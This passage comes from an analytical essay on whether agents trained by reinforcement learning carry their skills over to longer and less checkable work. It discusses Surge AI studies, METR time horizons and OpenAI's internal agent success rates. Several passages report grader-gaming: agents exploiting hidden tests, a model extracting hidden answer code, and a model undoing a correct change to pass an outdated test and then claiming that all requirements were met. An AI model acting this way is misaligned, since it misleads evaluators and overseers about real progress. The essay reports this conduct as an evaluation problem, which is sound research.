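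In June 2026, Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task. None solved more than 30%. Desai later gave the best result from that period as 26%. The trained Kimi model scored about the same, 25%, but on a revised version of the benchmark.

A single run on 20 tasks can't measure the gain precisely, and Surge's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 42. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs aren't enough to detect small differences, since chance events early in an attempt can change the hours of work that follow. The result is encouraging, but it would be weak evidence without the gains on the other benchmarks.

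### How the trained agents worked

To find out what a trained agent had learned, Mehta and colleagues compared its attempts with the original model's on coding tasks that only the trained agent had solved.

One of these was the task with 20 requirements on which the original model put two functions in the wrong place. The task involved FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. Requirement 18 was a tracking component with the two functions, get_stats() and reset_stats(), built into it. All 16 tests that the original model failed depended on the functions being there. The trained agent put them in the right place and passed all 137 tests, up from 121. The original model had understood the feature and chosen a sound design, but lost track of one detail between reading the specification and finishing the work.

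The trained agent also tested its work differently. Another task asked for default values in the definitions of both named and unnamed functions. The original model's code handled only unnamed functions, and its tests missed the problem because they covered only those too. The trained agent started with the specification's example of a named function, then tried other forms that might break its code.

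On a task about web pages that jump around as they load, the original model stopped the movement partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained agent first noted what had to stay. On one SWE-Marathon task, the agent had to write a program to decompress Zstandard files without access to the usual Zstandard software. The trained agent also wrote a program to compress files, so it could compress a file, decompress it and check that nothing had changed.

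*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes similar changes in the agent trained on office tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare a library's history books with records in several files. The original model read part of a spreadsheet, listed 44 books and checked only those. The trained agent compared two views of the whole workbook and found the same 347 authors in both before relying on them.

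Another task was to build a course schedule using only second-year courses. The original model noted the rule and rejected a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added that course and reported that the schedule met every requirement. The trained agent chose a permitted course and moved another one to fix the overload. The original model made a similar mistake in a software task when it undid a correct change to make an outdated test pass.

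Examples like these are easy to select, so Ritchie and colleagues also measured the behaviour of both versions on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a standard test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited files after passing a test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Retrieved information that the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

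These figures show that practice at office work changed how the agent wrote software. On its website, Surge compares the agent to an engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at running projects. But the share of attempts with a standard test rose by 36 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved rose by only 6. Running a test helps only if the agent can understand and fix the problems it reveals.

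The trained agent probably also failed some tasks that the original had solved. Ritchie and colleagues examined 77 newly solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but the net gain was about 42. If both figures come from the same runs, the agent lost about 35 tasks, and their examples don't show why it failed those.

The coding agent's new habits follow fairly directly from its training. The agent couldn't see the tests that graded the requested changes, so checking its own work was its best way to find errors before grading. It also earned less reward if it forgot a requirement or broke an existing feature. An agent can learn all three habits without learning anything new about web services.

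Better checking should help on SWE-Marathon too. Desai and colleagues had a language model sort 526 failures on ten kinds of task, and 524 showed signs of weak checking. However, 31% of the failures were mainly timeouts, and some agents got stuck repeating themselves, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In one harness, none of the 71 graded attempts that needed to summarise earlier work passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. The attempts that needed summaries may have been on harder tasks, but an agent that checks its work carefully can still lose track of it over many hours.

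Training on hidden tests can also teach an agent to cheat if the grader misses the cheating. Agents took a step towards cheating in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon attempts, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained a clear way around the tests. The benchmark's defences caught every case the audit identified. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, so strong coding agents don't necessarily learn to cheat. A developer who trains on similar tasks with weaker defences could make cheating more common and mistake it for progress.

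### How far to trust the gains

Neither Surge experiment shows that reinforcement learning on office work alone makes a model better at software. The office agent was first trained to imitate Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, so some of its new habits could have come from that imitation. The coding experiment used no imitation, but its training and test tasks were all technical work at a computer.

Surge AI reports one sign that reinforcement learning improved the office agent. In a task to update a library catalogue, the original model and a version trained only by imitation both gathered the right evidence but never wrote the required file. After reinforcement learning, the agent wrote the file and checked its contents. This is only one example, and the reward had encouraged the agent to finish normally.

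*T1* (2026) trained an agent on command-line tasks and measured the gains from supervised training and reinforcement learning separately. On a benchmark of long command-line tasks, the average score rose from 18.9 to 23.6 after supervised training, then to 27.9 after reinforcement learning. On another set of hard tasks, the share solved rose from 20.0% to 28.3% and then to 38.0%. Each stage accounted for roughly half of the gain. The split could be quite different in Surge's office experiment, because that agent had to apply its training to another subject.

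Each Surge experiment also rests on a single training run, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary between runs. The starting scores are uncertain too. Surge's run of the original Kimi model solved 26.5% of DeepSWE, while the public leaderboard gives 31.0% for the same model and harness. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard runs each system four times. With the leaderboard's figure as the baseline, the probability that luck explains the DeepSWE gain rises from 0.8% to 5.5%.

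Surge sells training environments, so it benefits if AI companies believe that practice in them carries over to other work. Desai's company, Abundant AI, also builds environments for AI labs. The Surge papers are fairly open about their limits, and the coding paper reports that some individual gains could be luck. Independent replications would be more convincing, though.

For the dispute about short and long tasks, the biggest gap is that Surge didn't train another copy of either model on short tasks with the same amount of computing power. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that they didn't compare office tasks with an equal amount of software practice, or test which features of the office tasks mattered. The agents may have learned to check their work because the tasks were long, because the tests were hidden, or because the tasks were varied and well made.

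### Longer versions of familiar work

Other experiments test more directly whether skills carry over to longer tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on office-style workflows of up to 14 tool calls, then tested them on workflows of 16 to 18 and 24 to 28 calls. As training progressed, models with 4 and 8 billion weights passed a larger share of the checks on both. A model with 1.7 billion weights got worse at the longer workflows late in training. These scores include partial progress, so they don't measure how often agents finished a workflow.

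*Connect the Dots* (2026) trained agents on sequences of four tasks and reports gains on sequences of eight, and some improvement in settings the agents hadn't trained in. The results are preliminary. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, and both suggest that an agent can apply a skill to work about twice as long as the work it trained on.

Imitation gave a much worse result in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026). A model with 1.7 billion weights learned to complete all 20 short workflows in a set, but then completed only 5 of 20 that were twice as long and none of 20 that were four times as long. Models of the same size trained on the longer workflows completed 20 and 17 of them respectively, so a model this size can learn the longer work, but the first model didn't learn it from short examples. The only models that clearly struggled with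 length in these experiments had 1.7 billion weights, so small size may explain the poor result as much as imitation does.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) offers one reason reinforcement learning at a fixed length may not transfer. A token limit, like a turn limit, can train a model to stop too early. If the model does continue, it has to work from situations that did not occur in training.

Training on longer attempts can cause the opposite problem. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained with a longer horizon persisted more, which helped them recover from setbacks but also led them to keep working on some easy tasks after they had a good answer. When the researchers doubled the training horizon, success on one text-editing task fell from five of eight attempts to three, and the average attempt grew from 13 steps to 23.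 On another task, the agent often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

The software company Cognition saw something similar when it trained its coding model with about 100 times as much computing power. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that the model scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro but tended to overthink and check its work too much. Surge's coding agent checked its work better in fewer steps, so this training doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. An agent still has to judge when another check is worth the time, which depends on what the work is for.

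### When practice in one environment does harm

Two academic and industry studies from early 2026 found much less transfer than Surge did. Both used small models trained in one simple environment at a time, which makes it easier to see what a model learns from each environment.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, researchers at Meta and three universities trained separate copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After some supervised training, the copies were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated science laboratory, a box-pushing puzzle, a web shop and a simulated household. The researchers repeated each experiment three times. The last two columns of the table give changes in success rate, in percentage points.

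| Training environment | Characters of text per turn | Average steps | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| Web shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Each copy of the model improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. Training on the laboratory or the puzzle did the least harm to performance elsewhere. The researchers think this is because both gave the model a lot of text to sort through and required long, difficult plans. Realism seemed to matter less, since training on the abstract puzzle left the model better at laboratory tasks than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks look more like laboratory work.

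The household copy might have lost more elsewhere only because it had learned more. To test this, the researchers trained the puzzle copy for longer, until its gain reached 68 points. The puzzle copy still ranked ahead of the household and web shop copies on unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence about planning is thin. It comes from only four environments, whose average lengths fell in a narrow range, from 34 to 44 steps. The length measure also counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it mixes task length with difficulty.

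The evidence about the amount of text is better because the researchers varied it directly. The model averaged 18.0% in the other three environments before web shop training and 13.3% afterwards. When the researchers added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, the average was 17.7%, which is nearly all of the loss recovered. The benefit was smaller for the puzzle and household environments. Having to ignore irrelevant details seems to make a model rely less on the quirks of one environment, but here it mostly prevented losses and didn't create new skill.

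Written reasoning also affected transfer. After training on household tasks, the model succeeded on 30.5% of web shop tasks if it had reasoned in writing before each action. Without written reasoning, it succeeded on 1.0%, although it had still become much better at household tasks. A model can evidently learn one environment very well by picking up patterns that don't help in others.

Xi and colleagues studied five environments and found small gains instead of losses. On average, training in one environment raised success in the others by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. The best transfer was from a search tool to a web shop, where the larger model's score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, but afterward it searched for the important details, as it had learned to do when answering questions.

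They also explain why training in the grid world made the larger model so much worse at shopping. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on that list. The web shop provides no list, so the agent had to work out what it could do and often got it wrong. A business owner has no such list either, so an environment that supplies one may train away a skill the job requires.

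Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach an agent to check its work. In every setting, more than 10% of the failures Xi and colleagues examined involved confirmation bias, where the agent was too sure of its answer and didn't look for evidence against it. In the web shop, agents trained in other environments also lost track of what they had already learned, which accounted for 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in the shop.

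Surge's agents may have done better because their models were much larger or because their training was more varied. The office tasks covered 27 kinds of work and many tools, so a trick that worked with only one tool would rarely have earned much reward. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

Developers can also avoid relying on transfer by training an agent in many environments. Xi and colleagues trained a model in the web shop and then in a crafting game. It learned the game slightly better than a model trained on the game alone, and its shopping score barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. These results favour training in many environments, but such training only helps with work that someone has turned into an environment.

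### Finishing work and choosing goals

Ritchie and colleagues think their agent also got better at forming goals. In one task, it had to calculate how often clicks on a shop's homepage led to visits to the store. The original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, noticed that this was strange, but carried on. The trained agent divided visits by clicks, which took more than careful checking because it had to understand what the person wanted from the calculation.

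But that person had already chosen the larger goal. Surge AI gives the example of an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent has to find the budget, compare each tool's cost with its use, and notice that a cheap tool with few users supports an important system. Training on such work could teach it to choose good subgoals. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the company should cut costs or spend more to expand.

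Each training task came with a program that graded the result, so someone had decided beforehand what counted as success. The coding tasks were especially precise, with separate requirements and clear limits on what the agent could change. The habit of following a specification strictly is very useful when the specification is good, but an open-ended task has no complete specification.

SWE-Marathon gives agents more freedom by describing the result and leaving the method to them. An agent that writes a compiler has to choose a design early, and a poor choice may cause trouble hours later, so success probably takes some strategic competence. But most tasks involve copying or translating existing software. They usually come with some tests to run along the way, so the agent can often find out within minutes whether part of its design works.

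The evidence is therefore much stronger that habits for finishing work transfer than that skill at choosing goals does. Those habits could help an agent run a business. An agent that tests its assumptions might notice in March that a product is selling at a loss, instead of finding out from the December accounts. But it would first have to think of checking that product's costs, and then decide whether to raise the price, drop the product or accept the loss to attract customers.

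## How the length of checkable tasks has grown

Each of Surge AI's experiments compares two versions of one model, whereas METR's time horizons track the progress of several companies' leading models on long tasks over years. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the record shows what happens when tasks get longer but stay easy to check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says length seemed worth measuring because agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

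### From an hour to a working week

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The table shows how the record changed after that. The figures for o3 and Grok 4 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

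| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
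| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its set of tasks twice. It added longer tasks in January 2026, but by its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) the best models had nearly exceeded the range those could measure too. It released another set in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer to finish, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

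If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 46 hours, which is close to what METR found. Agents probably don't fail at a constant rate, as Ord came to accept, but if they did, a rise from one hour to 40 would mean that the chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work had dropped from 50% to 1.7%. The improvement is large even without that assumption.

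### Too few long tasks

The estimates for 2026 are much less precise than those for 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were exact, the doubling time over that year could be anything from two months to almost five.

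The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Repeating the tasks adds little information because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. METR makes six attempts at every task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

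Understanding AI concluded from the same problem that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR reached a similar view of its own numbers. It published the figure for Claude Mythos Preview with a warning about measurements above 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" is best read as meaning that the model had exceeded the range the tasks could measure. The November tasks extend that range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

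Cheating also makes measured time horizons uncertain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. A model that learned to exploit graders during training would appear to have a longer horizon without being better at long tasks, unless evaluators caught every exploit.

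### What the human times can and can't support

A time horizon also depends on the accuracy of the human times behind it. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the set that METR used until the November update. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, says these estimates are more common among the long tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models.

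*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people fail is harder than the successful people's times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could be 5 hours or 28.

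The doubling time held up much better, and moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor c, every horizon is too short by c as well, and c cancels in the ratio of a later horizon to an earlier one:

cH₂ / cH₁ = H₂ / H₁

An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and METR's published data can't rule this out. Suppose the people who did the week-long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. Measured at the slower group's speed, today's horizon would be 80 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be about 3.2 months instead of 3.7.

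Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's method, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They assume only that difficulty rises with human time, at a rate that can vary. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

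This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part. The leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and difficulty rose fairly steadily with length between 30 minutes and about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the old set. The increase from one hour to twelve is therefore probably as impressive as it looks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same steady relation beyond 30 hours. If 40-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult than 20-hour ones, the next doubling will reflect little improvement in ability.

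In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a different objection, that extrapolations of the trend far exceed the task lengths OpenAI and Google report from their internal work.

### How much reinforcement learning explains

Horizons were doubling every seven months long before anyone trained language models on checkable problems at scale. Larger models and more pretraining seem to have been enough to sustain that pace. If the old trend had continued, it would have produced nearly three of the roughly five doublings between March 2025 and November 2026. As a rough estimate, reinforcement learning therefore needs to explain at most half of the doublings. But the old trend might have slowed without that training, in which case it contributed more.

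*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) was an early attempt to see the effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that a large increase would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon's doubling time was around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and around 135 days in 2025. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than before, but there was no very large jump, even though the companies had greatly expanded this kind of training.

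Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had passed eight hours. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, one doubling every 135 days would have led to 5.8 hours by then, which is just inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. So the February result looks like the jump Greenblatt had expected, but it could also be the 2025 trend continuing, with a measurement that came out high by chance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's horizons, a mathematics index and a broad index of capabilities, and checked how well each predicted later results. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. This is consistent with a large role for reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning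 models. But Epoch AI notes that three things changed within a few months of one another: companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use far more computing power on each answer. We can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. They also work together, since Ord's comparison of two Claude models suggests that much of the effect of reinforcement learning was to let a model make good use of more tokens.

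*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, used the reinforcement learning explanation to forecast that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months by the end of the year. By its estimate, horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, while computing power for training had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons could grow faster than computing power because reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of training. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a company can expand it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half, the same expansion multiplies the total budget by 5.5.

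One reader argued in a comment on the article that the slowdown had already begun. The reader said the 80% time horizon had risen quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier growth rate after o3. GPT-5's results give this some support. Its 50% horizon was 49% longer than o3's, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, compared with o3's 20. Training might have produced one large gain in reliability and smaller gains after that.

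The forecast did not come true on the 50% horizon, where the November estimate of 3.6 months almost matches the pace at the start of the year. That could mean that reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or that another source of progress took over. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed to AI that automates AI research. If that is right, part of the rise in 2026 came from faster discovery of better methods of every kind, including better reinforcement learning.

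That explanation is hard to assess from outside. The published finding uses an internal capabilities index instead of time horizons, and the public report omits the reasons for crediting automation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times and accepts it, but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's time horizons for public models are consistent with that more modest reading.

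### Whether long tasks stay long

In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, then raised that forecast to more than 100 hours after Opus 4.6. The horizon of one working week that METR reported in November falls between the two forecasts. But in a March 2026 essay, Cotra doubts that the number will matter much beyond that point, because very long projects can usually be divided into shorter ones.

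Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a small browser game is a little easier to split, though the person who writes the rules keeps having to change the graphics. A month-long project usually goes faster with a design document and several people working on separate parts, and a project that takes years nearly always has milestones and a team. If long projects could always be divided this way, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it.

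This is the argument for short skills applied to working weeks instead of single steps, and it has the same weakness because it depends on somebody dividing the project well. Cotra thinks it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to finish it. Good specifications help a great deal. By March 2026, when their measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, because much of the work was already divided in the specification.

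Cotra could think of few tasks that are really a year long, meaning that no one can break them up in advance. The one suggestion was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI has begun to contribute to work of that kind. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers.

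METR bases the length of a task on how long people take to complete it, so it cannot assign a length to these open problems, which nobody had solved. Astra's record suggests that AI can contribute to a very long search when there is a sure way to recognise success. But contributions can range from a routine calculation to the central idea, so this is only loose evidence of how long a task the model can do alone. OpenAI credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate here too.

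A proof is also weaker evidence of reliability than a time horizon, since one success in thousands of attempts is enough if a checker can identify it. Mathematics also allows for checks along the way. A checker can verify a lemma in the first week, and the model can build on it, long before anyone can tell whether the whole argument will succeed. A shop owner, by contrast, can't be that certain in March that the decisions made in January were right.

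### Transfer or practice at longer tasks

METR's chart alone can't show whether training on short tasks is enough to produce long time horizons, because two companies could produce the same curve in different ways. One could train its models only on software tasks that take people an hour or less, and the skills could carry over so well that the time horizon rises to 40 hours. The other could lengthen its training tasks as its models improve, until they are practising on 40-hour tasks.

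Telling whether models learn to complete longer tasks by practice or by transfer requires comparing each model's horizon with the length, in human time, of the longest tasks it trained on. The horizon should stay close to that length if models learn mainly by practice, and increasingly exceed it if they learn by transfer.

The early evidence somewhat favours transfer. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the mathematics problems used to train the first open reasoning models took a person about five minutes each. Within a few months of those models' release, the leading models had time horizons of an hour or more. But the leading models had also been pretrained extensively, and their developers may already have been training them on longer software tasks.

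The published cases for 2026 are compatible with models having trained on tasks as long as those at their time horizon. Alibaba trained a model on software projects where the slowest attempt in a group often took four hours or more. If agents work five to ten times faster than people, a four-hour attempt covers 20 to 40 hours of human work, about as long as tasks at the November horizon. The leading American companies may have trained on longer or shorter tasks.

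METR's trend is even harder to read as transfer because its tasks are software work that a program can check, which is also what companies train on most. Epoch AI found a hint that progress is slower away from that training. Three measures it examined sped up with reasoning models, but progress followed a single straight line on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits, although it had only about a year of earlier results to compare with. If the faster pace did not extend even to WeirdML, which is also programming checked by a program, the METR trend is a poor guide to how quickly models are improving at work that nobody has turned into a training task.

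## Work whose success is slow or hard to judge

A program can't grade a decision to open a second shop or a scientist's choice of what to study next the way it can grade a finished compiler. The faster progress that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Better evidence about such work came in the second half of 2026, from METR tasks that require judgment and from AI companies' records of the work they give to agents.

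### Designing tests and rating arguments

In one of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. METR specializes in designing evaluations, so its researchers should be able to recognize a good one. But a count of useful designs, like a pass-or-fail reward, can miss progress, because it would stay at zero even if the designs improved from hopeless to nearly usable.

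In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers disagree about the answers to most of their questions, so there is no answer key, but an expert can often tell a good argument from a bad one. A benchmark called LMCA, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the same skill. Epoch AI describes it as 560 texts that each defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. A model rates the arguments too, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts':

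r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where xᵢ is the model's rating of argument i, yᵢ is the experts' rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The score is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no such relation. A model that is two points too generous to every argument loses nothing. The arguments have only about 1.5 ratings each, so disagreement among the experts probably keeps even an excellent judge well below 1.

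In September, METR (2026) used LMCA and an open-ended research task to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Researchers at Anthropic also think that models are typically worse at questions nobody can settle by experiment or proof, which worries them because much of the work of making advanced AI safe involves such questions. Rating an argument takes only minutes, so task length can't explain weak results on it.

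The contrast also appears within a single model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. One would expect this of a model whose training rewarded it for reaching goals and seldom for choosing them, but the evidence comes from one model on one task.

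### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Agents at AI companies now do a lot of work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The table shows the estimated share completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

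| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The unaided success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person helped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. With help, agents may have succeeded about twice as often as the unaided figures suggest.

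Agents did badly at inference code, even though tests can catch many of its errors and a stopwatch can measure its speed. They did well at deciding whether a training run had gone wrong, which can take judgment. How easily results can be checked therefore doesn't alone explain the difference. Inference code may be harder because it has to fit into a large system that many other people are changing.

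The September post also explains that OpenAI produced figures of this kind by having another agent read each session's records for evidence of the outcome and classify the task as a success or a failure. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome stayed uncertain, which are likely to include much of the work whose success is hard to judge. Even these figures therefore probably reflect tasks with a recognisable result more than other tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

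### A changing mix of tasks

The October figures are about twice the March ones or more, but the tasks changed as well as the agents. Researchers who see agents improve will give them harder tasks, even among tasks of the same length. Suppose that in March, 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks were routine, and agents completed 27% of those and 7% of the rest, for an overall rate of 23%. By October, only 40% of the tasks are routine, and agents complete 70% of those and 30% of the rest, for an overall rate of 46%. On the March mix, the October agents would have completed 62%, so the published figures would understate the improvement.

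The bias can also run the other way. If researchers learn what agents do well and stop asking for anything else, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI's description of the work shows signs of both biases. Delegation of higher-level and longer tasks became more common during 2026, but monitoring of training runs, which agents do well, also grew notably.

### Naam's comparison

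Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam converted each model's score on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities into the 80% time horizon that METR's trend would imply. The implied horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam also gives larger ratios. The most capable model of September 2026 had an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio of 133 partly reflects a difference between models, so 33 is the fairer number.

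An 80% horizon of 12 minutes looks odd beside OpenAI's other result, that agents finish nearly half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Both can be true if some requests fail however short they are. Suppose 17% of requests are impossible, or too vague for anyone to carry out, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 3.8 hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is

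0.83 × 0.5^(t / 3.8)

This agent completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 48% of three-hour tasks, close to both of OpenAI's figures. It completes 28% of six-hour tasks, a little below the 35% that OpenAI reports for tasks of four to eight hours.

Without the hopeless requests, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 73 minutes, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to between 5 and 6. Even a rise in the share of hopeless requests from 17% to 18% would cut the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 8, with no change in the agent's ability. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied, but a small change in what researchers asked for could hide a good deal of progress.

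The 17% figure is only an illustration, and critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam. A fivefold gap would still be large. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favours well-defined tasks over the messier work of a real job. That seems right, and it means neither number is the true horizon. METR's is based on well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's is based on whatever its researchers happened to delegate, including requests a new employee would have sent back with questions.

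### Faster research with people in charge

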